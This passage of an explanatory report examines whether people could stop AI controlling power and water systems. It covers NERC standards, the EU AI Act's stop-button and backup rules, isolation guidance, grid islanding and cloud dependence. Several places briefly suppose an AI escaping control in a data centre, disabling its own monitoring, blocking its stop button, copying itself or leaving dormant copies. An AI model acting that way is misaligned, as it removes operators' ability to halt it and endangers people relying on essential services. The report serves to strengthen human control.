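The best rule might not need to define AI. NERC could require operators to demonstrate essential tasks, such as opening a given breaker or relieving an overloaded line, without any software whose decisions engineers can't fully check. This would cover neural networks and language models but not simple relays. CIP-010 could likewise require a test of the system's decisions after any change to a program, a model or a model's instructions that might affect them. Utilities would argue about what "fully check" means, and some old control software might also fall short of that standard. That would be inconvenient, but operators should be able to manage without that software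 too.

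## What do the EU AI Act's stop-button and oversight rules require?

NERC's standards don't mention AI, but the European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law, regulates it directly. Vendors of "high-risk" AI must design it so that people can oversee it and halt it with a stop button or a similar procedure. Some of the AI used in power, water and other essential services is high-risk. However, the rule doesn't require a utility to show that it can keep the service running after the AI is stopped. In July 2026, EU lawmakers postponed the rule until at least December 2027.

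The Act doesn't exclude AI from any control function in infrastructure. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) confirm that companies may sell and use high-risk AI if it meets the Act's requirements.

### Which infrastructure AI is high-risk?

AI can count as high-risk under the Act if it is a safety component of a product, such as a lift, that needs an outside safety check under EU law. It can also qualify if its use is listed in Annex III. Point 2 of that list covers safety components used in supplying electricity, gas, heating and water, in managing road traffic, and in running critical digital infrastructure such as data centres and public telephone networks.

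A part counts as a safety component if it has a safety function, or if its failure endangers people or property. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act, narrowed the first test to parts whose intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. AI that only improves efficiency or convenience doesn't qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Because the vendor states the intended purpose, it could try to avoid this classification by describing a pump controller as an energy saver, but the exception for dangerous failures should prevent that.

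The stop-button rule wouldn't cover a language model that has escaped control in a data centre, because the model is not a safety component of the data centre. Article 55 of the Act separately requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks, among other duties, but it doesn't mention a stop button.

Recital 55, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, describes safety components as parts that protect infrastructure but aren't needed for it to function. This is an odd test for shutdown planning because the more a water company depends on an AI for ordinary operation, the less the AI looks like a safety component, even though that dependence is a good reason to regulate it. The Act's test for dangerous failures would probably still cover such an AI, and that test is in an article, which outranks a recital.

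The European Commission's draft guidelines, from May 2026, give examples of AI systems that are high-risk and systems that are not. The Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, but none seems to have appeared by early December. The final guidelines won't be binding either. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, according to the general principles chapter of the Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026).

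| What the AI does | High-risk in the draft? | The Commission's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Measures pressure in a water network | Yes | It is a safety component, and recital 55 gives this example |
| Predicts sewage overflows that affect drinking water | Yes | It is a safety component |
| Spots anomalies in grid data to support decisions on load, stability or shutdown | Yes | It supports critical functions |
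| Warns a grid control room of a coming outage | No | It is one precaution among several, and the operator acts |
| Forecasts electricity demand | No | Other systems handle the core safety functions |
| Forecasts grid imbalances, for example every 15 minutes | No | It has no direct link to harm |
| Watches the grid's networks for cyberattacks | No | It serves only cybersecurity |
| Predicts maintenance on a gas pipeline | No | Separate safety systems keep working |

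Some of these distinctions are hard to defend. The tool that supports shutdown decisions and the one that warns of outages could be the same software. The European Commission excludes the outage tool partly because an operator makes the decision, but says elsewhere in the draft that human involvement does not affect classification. It also concedes that a faulty imbalance forecast could affect grid stability and the electricity supply. The July amendment makes AI a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety, so the final guidelines should probably reconsider that example.

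Under the draft, an AI is also less likely to count as a safety component if a backup system could prevent the harm when the AI fails. This sensibly rewards independence, because a plant that keeps a separate conventional trip may spare its AI vendor the high-risk rules. But the vendor classifies the AI before selling it, and a utility might remove the backup years later.

Recital 55 excludes parts that serve only cybersecurity. One of the Commission's examples is an AI decoy that lures attackers and neutralises threats in real time. An AI firewall that mistakenly blocks a command to open a breaker would probably be exempt too, as it is in Montana. The draft doesn't support the argument that the July amendment covers the firewall because its failure endangers people.

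The Commission also treats infrastructure AI as high-risk only if its user is a "critical entity", an organisation that an EU country has identified under the Critical Entities Resilience (CER) Directive. The same pressure controller could therefore be high-risk in a city but not in a small town. Vendors may not know which customers are critical, so the Commission suggests that those customers require compliant AI in their contracts without revealing their status. Point 2 does not cover AI in the nuclear parts of a power station.

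Article 6(3) lets a vendor exempt AI on the Annex III list if it poses no significant risk of harm and does one of four limited jobs: performing a narrow procedural task, improving work a person has finished, spotting departures from past decisions, or preparing for an assessment. A tool that formats pressure readings for a report might qualify, but one that moves valves would not. Adding a human approver is not enough to get the exemption. Splitting a controller into harmless-looking modules doesn't work either, because the Commission assesses interacting modules as one system.

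### Article 14, clause by clause

The current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires vendors to design high-risk AI so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use (paragraph 1). Oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse (paragraph 2). Oversight measures must match the AI's risks, autonomy and setting. The vendor can build them in, specify them for the user to carry out, or both (paragraph 3).

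Paragraph 4 lists what the people assigned to oversight must be able to do.

| Clause | Required ability | Example with an AI that controls water pressure |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand what the AI can and can't do, and notice when it goes wrong | The operator knows that the training data included no drought |
| (b) | Stay aware of the tendency to trust AI too much | The operator checks a gauge before accepting a recommendation |
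| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | The operator knows whether "92" means a valve position or a confidence score |
| (d) | Decide not to use the AI, or override or reverse its output | The operator reopens a valve that the AI closed |
| (e) | Intervene, or halt the AI with a stop button or similar procedure | The operator presses stop and the AI sends no more commands |

Paragraph 5 applies only to remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. Two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Gruetzemacher would also require two people for restarting infrastructure, but the Act has no such rule.

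Clause (e) requires that the AI, not the water network, can "come to a halt in a safe state". The Act doesn't define a safe state or specify how quickly the AI must reach it. The "similar procedure" the clause allows instead of a stop button could be a menu command in the AI's own software. It doesn't require a separate wire or regular tests of the button. The whole list applies only "as appropriate and proportionate", so a vendor might argue that a sudden stop would be too dangerous to allow.

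EU machinery law is stricter for ordinary machines, requiring their emergency stop to be available and working at all times, in every operating mode.

A regulator could argue that Article 14 already forbids an AI that can block its own stop button, because paragraph 1 requires that people can "effectively" oversee the system. Putting that requirement in a technical standard would be more dependable, because the Act presumes that vendors who follow an official EU standard comply with the matching rules. A standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-1, is in preparation. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service keeps up to date, European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one AI Act standard, on quality management, by October 2026.

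### Who has to do what

Under the Act, the provider is the company that develops an AI system and sells it under its own name, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces both definitions. When a water company buys a pressure controller, the vendor is the provider and the water company is the deployer. A water company that builds its own controller has both sets of duties.

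The vendor must supply the stop function, explain how to use it and identify any oversight measures the water company must carry out. Under Article 26, the water company must follow the instructions, monitor the AI and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If it has reason to think the AI presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the vendor and the authorities.

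This duty to suspend is probably the closest the Act comes to requiring a fallback. If a company can't supply water without the AI, suspending the AI would cut people off, but the Act doesn't require the company to prepare for that.

A water company can also become a provider by accident. If it buys a demand forecaster and lets the forecasts set pump speeds, it changes the tool's purpose. That may make the tool high-risk and shift the vendor's duties to the company, including the duty to provide a stop function. The July amendment requires the original vendor to help by sharing documents and known failure modes and by giving technical access. The vendor is exempt if it clearly specified that customers must not turn the product into high-risk AI, and many vendors will presumably put that in their terms.

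AESIA's *Human oversight guideline* (2025), a non-binding guide from Spain's AI regulator, advises vendors to document how to interrupt the AI, and users to decide how much autonomy to allow and write a matching procedure. It generally recommends that a person validate each action of a high-risk system. That works for the guide's example of a doctor who approves insulin doses, but not for a controller that adjusts valves every few seconds.

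AESIA also wants every system to have a means of immediate deactivation, however autonomous it is. It leaves recovery of the work the AI was doing to a business continuity plan, which Article 14 itself doesn't require.

### Backups under Article 15

Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) points out that the article's robustness and cybersecurity requirements apply only to high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Article 15* page says vendors "may" achieve robustness through redundancy, which "may include backup or fail-safe plans", so they can choose another method.

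Article 15 doesn't require a backup that uses conventional automation or manual control. A vendor that does provide a backup can use a second copy of the same model, which would probably make the same mistakes as the first.

The Act describes a fail-safe plan as a mechanism that lets an AI system safely interrupt its own operation when it encounters certain anomalies or leaves set limits (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 75*). This would be useful if a burst main produced pressures unlike any in the model's training data. But a fault could disable the mechanism along with the model if both are part of the same software. A simple logic device outside the AI, like the one industrial suppliers have described, would be safer.

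Article 15 also requires AI to resist unauthorised outsiders who try to alter its behaviour. That clause doesn't cover an AI agent that disables its own monitoring, because the agent isn't an outsider. For systems that keep learning, vendors must deal with feedback loops, in which a model's biased output becomes its later input. For example, a pressure controller might learn from pressures that its own bad settings caused.

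### Stopping an AI that controls water pressure

Suppose an AI controls the pumps and valves of a city's water network. Pipes burst if the pressure is too high. If it is too low, dirty groundwater can enter through leaks, and fire hydrants may not work properly. The water company is a critical entity and has no independent backup, so the controller is almost certainly high-risk.

The AI starts moving valves strangely, and an operator presses stop. The AI halts within a second and leaves the pumps at their last setting, 1,000 cubic metres an hour. An inspector watching this would probably conclude that the vendor had complied with clause (e).

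Overnight, the city's demand falls to 400 cubic metres an hour, and the surplus of 600 goes into a storage tank. If the tank has room for 2,400 cubic metres, it is full after four hours. Unless someone then slows the pumps, the tank overflows or pressure rises in the pipes. In the morning, demand climbs above 1,000 and supply falls short.

Stopping the pumps along with the AI would be worse, because the tank would start to empty immediately. Ideally, the stop button would transfer the pumps to a conventional controller that holds a fixed pressure, and staff would know how to adjust it. The Act requires neither the controller nor the staff. Measured against the four standards of exclusion, independence, fallback and demonstrated operation, Article 14 provides only about half of a fallback, because operators can switch the AI off but may have no other system to run the pumps.

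The stop command may also depend on AI. If the controller runs at a pumping station 20 kilometres away, the command might cross a telephone network that another AI manages. In its draft, the European Commission says AI that optimises a network or predicts its load is not high-risk. An AI firewall on the route would probably be exempt too. The Act doesn't bar AI from any part of this path.

A selector switch at each pumping station would solve much of the problem. Turning it would disconnect the AI's outputs and connect the conventional controller without sending a message over any network. Someone would have to drive there unless the station was staffed, but the four hours the tank provides would usually be enough.

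### Later dates and old systems

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed the high-risk rules for Annex III systems, which include infrastructure AI, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, the new date is 2 August 2028. The EU attributed the delay to late standards and the slow creation of national authorities. The delay is fair to vendors, who would otherwise have had to comply without knowing how, but it lets utilities install AI controllers without the stop function the rules will require for another 16 months.

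The regulation also moved machinery out of the main high-risk regime. The Commission must instead add equivalent AI requirements to the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. It could specify there that AI must not be able to block a machine's emergency stop.

Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly. The exemption covers the type and model of AI, so a vendor that sells one pressure controller in November 2027 could keep selling identical ones in 2035 without meeting Article 14. Water equipment often stays in service for decades, so exempt controllers could remain common for a long time.

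High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if nobody changes them. This could matter a lot for the water sector, because cities own many of Europe's water companies, though whether a city-owned company counts as a public authority may depend on its legal form.

It is also unclear whether retraining a model counts as a significant change in design. If it does, most machine-learning controllers will lose their exemption fairly soon. Otherwise, a controller could remain exempt even if it behaves quite differently from the version the vendor first sold.

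### Do the NIS2 and CER directives fill the gap?

Two EU directives from 2022 cover some of what the AI Act leaves out. CER deals with the resilience of essential services, and NIS2 with the security of their networks and computers. Each EU country applies them through its own laws, so the details vary.

CER requires critical entities to assess their risks at least every four years. They must also take measures to resist and recover from incidents, including business continuity measures, and prepare their staff through training and exercises. The list of critical entities also determines whose infrastructure AI is high-risk, so a water company whose vendor must supply a stop button must also have a continuity plan. That plan should cover an AI failure that cuts off a city's water, since this would be an incident.

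On paper, this closes much of the gap, but CER doesn't require an exercise with the AI switched off, so a company could prepare carefully for floods and sabotage while assuming its AI will keep working through both.

NIS2 requires backups, continuity planning and attention to suppliers' security. It also calls for secured emergency communications where appropriate. These could protect a stop command, but AI could still manage the network, as it could with the British amendment's secure channels. NIS2 matters more than CER for telephone companies and data centres, because CER's resilience duties don't apply to digital infrastructure.

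National regulators could go further without a new EU law. They could require every critical entity to include the loss of its AI controllers in its CER risk assessment and to hold an exercise in which staff run the service without the controllers.

### Criticism of Article 14

Legal scholars have mostly criticised the assumption that people can oversee AI well. According to HumanXAI (2026), Melanie Fink's analysis of Article 14 points to evidence that cognitive limits and automation bias (the tendency to trust a machine's output too much) make oversight less effective. Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier argued in 2025 that the Act requires vendors to make overseers aware of automation bias but doesn't adequately address causes such as poor design and working conditions. An operator who knows about the bias may still accept the AI's advice when tired and faced with many alarms.

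The Act combines human oversight with other requirements, such as those on accuracy and robustness. Article 14(2) gives oversight particular importance for risks that remain after vendors have met those requirements. The duties are also meant to vary with the level of risk, and *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* offers criteria for adjusting human oversight and technical robustness accordingly. Under that approach, a regulator could set much stricter requirements for an AI that controls a city's water than for one that sorts job applications.

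This reply is reasonable, but it depends on the other requirements being strong, and Article 15 makes backups optional. The criticism also applies more to knowing when to press a stop button than to pressing it. An independent pressure gauge, like the separate displays in nuclear control rooms, would probably help an operator decide when to press it more than a training course on automation bias would.

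AESIA suggests a good way to test oversight. In a test environment, the vendor's system deliberately produces wrong outputs, and the user checks whether staff notice. A water company could use a false pressure reading, then have the same shift press stop and run the simulated network until morning.

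## Can essential services be cut off from outside networks and keep running?

EU law requires operators of essential services to plan for disruption, but doesn't specify how long they must be able to manage alone. In its CI Fortify guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate (2025), the agency responsible for Australia's cyber security, encourages operators to prepare to disconnect their most important control systems from the internet and all other networks for three months. Disconnecting would also cut off any AI in the cloud, so an operator that can do it is much closer to running without AI, though it would still have to deal with any AI on its own premises.

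### Air gaps, one-way links and isolation on demand

An air-gapped system never has a network connection to the outside. A one-way link, or data diode, lets readings out but can't carry anything back, typically because one end of an optical fibre has only a transmitter and the other only a receiver. With isolation on demand, the operator uses ordinary connections until a threat appears and then disconnects them.

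| Design | What it blocks | What still gets in | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air gap | Online attackers, remote commands and cloud AI | Updates on USB drives, contractors' laptops, new equipment | Late security updates, site visits by vendors, no outside monitoring |
| One-way link | Anything coming back along the link | Whatever people carry in | Special hardware, and trouble with software that expects a reply |
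| Isolation on demand | The same as an air gap, but only once staff disconnect | Whatever arrived before, and whatever people carry in afterwards | Separate equipment, manual work during isolation, regular tests |

The best-known failure of an air gap is Stuxnet, malware that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site and was discovered in 2010. It probably crossed the gap on a USB drive. Isolation can increase this risk. In July 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) and agencies in Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US published joint advice on isolating vital systems. They warn that staff will depend on removable drives during isolation, while the machines that scan those drives for malware may no longer get updates.

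One-way links have practical problems too. Many devices exchange short replies before they send data, and a badly installed diode drops those replies. But a working diode can stay connected in an emergency. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC, 2026) suggests keeping one-way links connected while isolating the rest of a site, so that people outside can still see its readings.

A one-way link also stops people outside from sending commands, including one to open the breaker that feeds a dangerous data centre. A utility that isolated each substation completely would lose its remote off switch, so the isolated zone has to include the control room, the breaker and the line between them. The joint advice suggests dedicated fibres for that line. A utility that has to use a telephone company's network should treat it as hostile and encrypt the traffic with its own equipment. Encryption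 makes it very hard for AI in the telephone network to forge a command, but it can't stop the AI from blocking one.

### AI inside the air gap

A trained model doesn't need the internet to run. Some local controllers already contain small models, and a control room can run a language model on its own server. Either kind of model could be installed with new equipment or through an update from a technician's laptop. An air gap would make it harder for the model to copy itself elsewhere or receive commands from outside, but it wouldn't stop the model from opening the wrong valve.

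Long isolation could also make a local model less accurate, because conditions would no longer resemble its training data. A utility that supplies only hospitals and waterworks for a month will have a pattern of demand that its forecasting model was probably never trained on, and the vendor won't be able to send a new version.

In an isolation test, staff could disconnect the outside links first and then switch off the local AI models. The first step alone would show how much the service depends on the cloud, but not whether staff could run it without AI.

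### What the isolation guidance asks for

The Australian guidance covers "critical services", those that people need to survive or that support national security and economic stability. Operators should keep these running even if other services suffer. They should also be able to rebuild the isolated systems completely from offline backups, because an attacker may have planted something beforehand that activates after the disconnection. Rebuilding this way would also help against dormant copies of an AI.

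CISA launched an American CI Fortify initiative in May 2026. According to *CISA's "CI Fortify" Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, CISA asks operators to prepare for "weeks to months" of isolation and to assume that attackers are already inside their control networks. Operators first identify the customers whose service can't stop, such as military sites and other lifeline services, and set a minimum level of supply for them. Then they work out which equipment they need to meet that minimum.

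Supplying essential services first is sensible, and it makes running without AI much more realistic. A utility that normally supplies 400 megawatts might need only 40 for its hospitals, waterworks and emergency services. Operators with telephones and printed procedures may well manage that load, even if they could no longer run the whole system efficiently.

The NCSC's principles, from January 2026, call for an isolation plan and regular tests of it, but don't specify how long the isolation should last. They are "goals rather than minimum requirements". Industrial News' *NCSC urges CNI to plan cyber response* reports that the NCSC has also urged operators to plan for severe cyber threats, citing attacks on Polish energy infrastructure. Canada has a similar initiative.

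The joint advice from July uses a fictional electricity transmission company to explain how to disconnect in stages. The company first blocks remote workers from its control systems, then blocks remote access from its own offices. Next it cuts every link between control and business networks. It then cuts the less important links between control networks, and finally isolates the vital systems completely. The company decides in advance what will trigger each stage.

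Hidden dependencies can make such a plan fail. Control systems often get the time, user logins or network addresses from a server on the business network. After disconnection, operators might be unable to log in, even though nobody has attacked the control system. The advice is therefore to test the isolation of all vital systems, since a test of only some may miss a dependency. It is also to keep a printed copy of the plan.

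None of this guidance is binding. Crowell & Moring expects the American version to be hard to ignore after an incident, because regulators, insurers and courts may treat it as a baseline. An operator that follows the guidance closely still may not know whether it can run in isolation for three months. The yearly test of a backup control centre under NERC's rules takes two hours. A longer test would reveal different problems, such as exhausted staff and shortages of fuel or water treatment chemicals. The joint advice warns that operators will compete for such supplies in a crisis.

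In 2021, attackers broke into the business network of Colonial Pipeline, which runs the largest refined-fuel pipeline in the US. The company had no workable way to isolate its control systems, and it shut down 8,850 kilometres of pipeline as a precaution. The US east coast had fuel shortages for a week. The Australian Signals Directorate attributes the shutdown to the dependence between the company's business and control systems.

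### The American "retro" pilot

The US Congress became interested in older technology after a cyberattack on Ukraine's grid in December 2015 cut power to more than 225,000 people for several hours. Workers restored power by going to substations and closing breakers by hand, and they were still operating some equipment manually more than two months later. *Securing Energy Infrastructure Act* (2019), a Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources report on a bill to study older technology as a defence, notes that Ukraine relied more on manual technology than most American utilities did.

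Senators Angus King and Jim Risch first introduced a version of the bill in 2016. Its supporters called the approach "retro", according to Route Fifty's *Plan to Dumb-Down the Power Grid In Name of Cybersecurity Passes Senate* (2018). Chris Cummiskey, a former Homeland Security official, told a reporter that older technology could restore power quickly, after which utilities could return to digital controls. This goal is more modest and cheaper than permanently replacing digital controls.

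Congress passed the measure in December 2019 as part of a defence act. It created a two-year pilot at the national laboratories to evaluate ways to protect the most critical energy controls, including the use of "analog and nondigital control systems", purpose-built controls and physical controls. The text reproduced by CustomsMobile doesn't mention manual procedures. The act authorised $10 million for the pilot and $1.5 million for a working group. Companies took part voluntarily, and no agency gained new power to regulate.

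The pilot's published results are mostly about digital security. The Department of Energy's *Securing Energy Infrastructure Executive Task Force* lists 20 categories of weakness in industrial controls, a searchable table of more than 75 security standards, a reference design for electricity control networks, and a national strategy for "cyber-informed engineering". None of these is a trial of an analogue device on a critical grid control. In December 2025, six years after the act became law, the department still described the final report as "coming soon".

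The act keeps confidential the information that companies share under the programme, so the laboratories may have tested analogue devices without publishing the results. Confidentiality probably encouraged companies to take part, but it leaves other utilities without evidence on what a non-digital backup costs or how well it works.

The 2022 strategy, which is still useful, calls for engineers to design equipment so that even a successful attack does limited harm. For instance, a mechanical limit on how far a valve can open restricts the damage that either a hacker or a faulty AI model can do. The Department of Energy is continuing this work, but its *CESER Strategic Plan 2026-2030* also includes technology to secure AI that operates or controls energy systems, so the department evidently expects AI to have a place in those controls.

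### How part of a grid runs as an island

A utility can disconnect its computers from the internet and still depend on electricity from elsewhere. Islanding deals with that dependence. Suppose a town uses 100 megawatts, 80 from local generators and 20 from the wider grid, and a fault cuts the town off from the wider grid.

Relays at the edge of the town detect the fault from abnormal voltage or frequency, and a breaker there opens so that the town doesn't try to feed the whole region. The town is now 20 megawatts short. Its generators slow down, and the frequency starts to fall from the normal 60 hertz at a rate of

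(shortage × normal frequency) ÷ (2 × H × generator capacity)

H is the number of seconds for which the energy stored in the spinning machines could supply their full output. If H is 4 and the generators have a capacity of 100 megawatts, a 20-megawatt shortfall makes the frequency fall from 60 hertz at 20 × 60 ÷ (2 × 4 × 100) = 1.5 hertz a second. It reaches 59.5 hertz, the level at which relays disconnect some customers, in a third of a second. If much of the generation is solar and H is 1, the frequency falls by 6 hertz a second and reaches 59.5 in less than a tenth of a second. A breaker can take nearly that long to open. Batteries help because they can respond very quickly.

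Once supply roughly matches demand, governors hold the frequency by giving each generator more fuel or steam when it slows and less when it speeds up. Operators or a central controller make slower adjustments, such as reconnecting customers when there is power to spare.

To rejoin the wider grid, the island has to match its voltage and frequency, and the two alternating currents must rise and fall almost together. One American standard requires generators of 1.5 to 10 megavolt-amperes (roughly megawatts) to be within 0.1 hertz, 3% of the voltage and 10 degrees of the cycle before they connect. A relay blocks the breaker until the match is close enough, because a bad connection can wreck a generator. (If the island collapses instead, operators have to restart it from a total blackout, which engineers call a black start.)

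### Where rules require islands and where they forbid them

NERC requires grid planners to identify where islands (sections of the grid cut off from the rest) might form, and to design automatic load shedding that can handle a shortage of up to 25% of an island's demand. Planners check this by simulation, not by cutting off a real town. European rules require larger power plants to be able to run in an island if the grid operator asks for it. Hospitals must meet a stricter standard on a smaller scale. In the US, their generators must generally take over essential circuits within 10 seconds, and staff must test them every month.

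Small generators usually have to stop supplying power when they are cut off from the main grid. IEEE 1547, the main American standard for connecting them, requires a generator in an unplanned island (a section that is cut off but still has power) to stop within two seconds. This protects repair crews who think a line is dead, and equipment that could be damaged when the grid reconnects. As a result, most rooftop solar panels shut down in a blackout. The standard allows planned islands, so a site with a battery and a switch that separates it from the grid can keep running.

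The relays and governors that act fastest during islanding still rely mainly on conventional automation. AI is more useful for slower jobs such as forecasting solar output and deciding when to charge a battery, though researchers have also trained neural networks to detect when part of a grid has become an island. CISA reports that vendors are equipping their devices with models that predict the grid's frequency behaviour. There is little public data on how many island controllers use machine learning.

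Even the slower jobs can determine whether an island keeps running. If a model forecasts a sunny, quiet afternoon and sells the battery's charge, the battery may be empty when a storm cuts the line. A fixed rule that keeps the battery at least half full would prevent this without removing the model, though the owner would lose some income on ordinary days.

### South Australia in 2016 and 2020

On 28 September 2016, storms damaged transmission lines in South Australia and caused a series of voltage dips. Several wind farms had a protection setting that cut their output after a certain number of dips, and together they lost 456 megawatts in less than seven seconds. The grid operator hadn't known about the setting. Replacing the lost power overloaded the main link to neighbouring Victoria, which then disconnected.

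The state was cut off from the rest of the grid with only about half the power it needed, roughly twice the relative shortage that NERC's planners must prepare for. The frequency fell too fast for load shedding to work, and about 850,000 customers lost power. An ordinary fixed setting, with no AI involved, was enough to cause the blackout because nobody responsible for the whole grid had taken it into account.

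Afterwards, the wind farms changed their settings, the grid operator required more conventional generators to stay running, and the state acquired a large battery. On 31 January 2020, a storm blew down transmission towers in Victoria and again cut South Australia off from the rest of the grid, along with a small part of western Victoria. This time the separated area kept running on its own for 17 days, until the operator reconnected it.

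Australia's bill for keeping the frequency stable reached a record of more than A$200 million that quarter, largely because of the separation. South Australia was exporting power when the line failed in 2020, so the island began with a surplus, which was easier to manage than a shortage. Its operators also had working telephones, internet and vendor support throughout, but the CI Fortify guidance is not to count on these.

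## What happens to independent control when vendors and cloud providers run the systems?

A utility can lose the ability to run in isolation without deciding to give it up. Much of the software that utilities buy now runs on the vendor's computers or on those of a cloud provider such as Amazon. Each purchase may be sensible, but after several, a fault at another company may prevent operators from opening their own breakers.

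### Four reasonable purchases

Suppose a utility runs 60 substations from its own control room. It buys a cloud service that displays readings from all of them better than its old screens. Two years later, it retires the old screens to save money. If the link to the cloud fails, operators can still send commands, but they have to phone someone at a substation to learn what the equipment is doing.

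The vendor then adds an AI optimiser, which recommends voltage settings every few minutes. The engineer who used to work these out retires, and the utility doesn't hire another. Without the link, the grid keeps running on its last settings, which may suit the load for a few hours.

Operators approve nearly every recommendation, so the utility lets the service send commands itself. To avoid maintaining two systems, the utility also sends the operators' own commands through the service. If the link to the service then fails, nobody in the control room can open a breaker. Relays in the substations still trip when a line is overloaded, but not when an AI in a data centre becomes dangerous, so someone has to drive to each substation. If six crews need 40 minutes per substation, including travel, they will take almost seven hours to reach all 60.

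The last purchase is a security improvement that requires technicians to confirm each login through a cloud service, even when they are standing in front of the controller. *Project 2023-09 Risk Management for Third-Party Cloud Services Drafting Team Update* (Folkerth, 2026) lists this kind of login check among the technologies that are moving to the cloud. When the link to the service fails, a technician at the substation can't log in, and the breaker's mechanical handle may be the only control left.

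The table shows what the utility still has after each purchase.

| What has moved to the cloud | If the link fails | If the vendor closes | If the vendor's AI is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Relays and remote commands | The same, until the utility rebuilds its displays | Everything, if the service also shows plain readings |
| Optimisation | The same, on the last settings | The same, but staff must relearn the planning | Readings and remote commands |
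| Commands | Relays and controls at each substation | The same, perhaps for months | Remote commands, if they don't pass through the AI |
| Login | Relays and mechanical handles | The same, until someone resets the controllers | Normal logins, unless the AI has to approve them |

The last cell matters because login services often use machine learning to block suspicious attempts. They may block a technician who logs in at 3 a.m. from a substation that nobody has visited for a year, because the login resembles an intruder's.

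The utility loses most of its independence with the third purchase. Before then, it could recover by hiring an engineer and buying some screens. The American Gas Association's *ICS Cloud Considerations* (2023) tells gas operators to presume that a control system they move to the cloud is no longer completely under their direct control.

### A satellite network, some solar inverters and a cloud region

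On 24 February 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine, attackers entered the management network of KA-SAT, a satellite internet service owned by the American company Viasat. Viasat later said the attackers got in through a misconfigured remote-access device. They then sent legitimate management commands to tens of thousands of modems, which overwrote part of the modems' memory and took them offline. Viasat shipped nearly 30,000 replacements.

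The German manufacturer Enercon, which used the service to monitor and control wind turbines remotely, lost its connection to about 5,800 of them in central Europe, with a combined capacity of 11,000 megawatts. The turbines kept running automatically because their controllers were on site and didn't need the link. Enercon took until mid-April to reconnect more than 95% of them. If the turbines had needed authorization from a remote server to keep running, the attack could have removed far more power than the 3,000 megawatts of fast reserve that continental Europe keeps for sudden losses.

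A supplier can also disable equipment without an attacker being involved. Solar inverters turn the direct current from solar panels into the alternating current that homes use. In November 2024, inverters made by the Chinese company Deye stopped working in the United States and some other countries. Their screens displayed a message that the product was not allowed in that country. Reuters linked the shutdown to a commercial dispute between Deye and Sol-Ark, an American supplier, but couldn't establish how many inverters had stopped.

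The shutdown had no known effect on the grid, but it wouldn't take an enormous number of inverters to affect it. At 10 kilowatts each, 300,000 household inverters add up to 3,000 megawatts. A later US executive order, dated 26 August 2026, covers foreign-made grid equipment, including software and vendors' remote access, according to Ampyx Cyber's *Bulk-Power System Executive Order 2026*. The order applies only to equipment at 69 kilovolts and above, so it seems to leave out household inverters.

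The third incident, on 20 October 2025, was an accident at Amazon. Two automatic programs that update internet addresses in its northern Virginia region interfered with each other and left the address of a major database service blank. Other programs couldn't find the database for almost three hours, and the resulting problems took more than 14 hours to clear. Amazon's engineers had to repair the address record by hand. Much like the technician at the substation, some customers couldn't log in to the console they would have used to deal with the outage.

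The outage disrupted banks, airlines and many others. United Airlines temporarily lost its app, website and some internal systems, and switched to backups. The outage doesn't seem to have caused any blackouts, perhaps because large utilities still run their main controls on their own computers. A government order to shut down a data centre because of a dangerous AI would similarly disrupt the centre's other customers, but the disruption might last for weeks.

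### Why today's standards assume that utilities own their computers

NERC's CIP standards have kept large utilities from making the third and fourth purchases, though mostly by accident. Morgan Lewis traces the standards to a set NERC filed in August 2006 and explains that they assume a utility owns and controls its critical systems. The utility lists its devices and then protects a perimeter around them. In a cloud, one program may run on many machines in several data centres and move between them, so the utility has no fixed devices to list.

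No CIP requirement forbids using the cloud. The obstacle is proving compliance, according to *The power industry needs a new path to the cloud*, an Energy Central post by Tom Alrich, who has blogged about the standards since 2013. A cloud service that monitors access to a utility's protected systems has to meet more than 50 requirements. The provider would probably have to prove it met them on every machine that ran any part of the service during a three-year audit period, and no provider will do that.

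Utilities with only low-impact systems may use the cloud. Folkerth, who is on the team drafting NERC's new cloud rules, reports that some smaller companies already run control centres for generators there. As they add solar and wind farms, these companies are crossing the 1,500-megawatt line at which stricter rules apply. They may then have to buy their own computers, which is inconvenient for them but probably good for the grid, because they are becoming big enough for an outage to affect everyone else.

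A utility that owns its servers and keeps them in its own building can also usually run them without an internet connection. NERC never made this a CIP requirement because its drafters assumed utilities would own their computers. New rules that drop this assumption will therefore have to require offline operation explicitly to preserve it.

NERC already lets utilities protect sensitive system information by controlling access to it instead of owning the equipment that stores it. Since January 2024, utilities have been able to keep this information in the cloud. The rules now cover who can use the information rather than where it is, according to Faulhefer's *BCSI in the Cloud* (2026). If the utility encrypts its files and keeps the keys, the provider can't use them. This works well for storage, but an AI service has to read the data to process it. The drafting team discussed the same difficulty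 with cloud software in general, according to NERC's *Project 2023-09 Risk Management for Third-Party Cloud Services Drafting Team Meeting* (2024).

### Project 2023-09 and the CIP-100 drafts

NERC's *Standard Authorization Request* (2024) charters Project 2023-09 to "enable but not require" cloud services for systems that the CIP standards cover. The project team spent the first half of 2025 trying to fit cloud services into the existing standards, but found that this needed too many changes. In August 2025 it started on a separate "100-series" instead.

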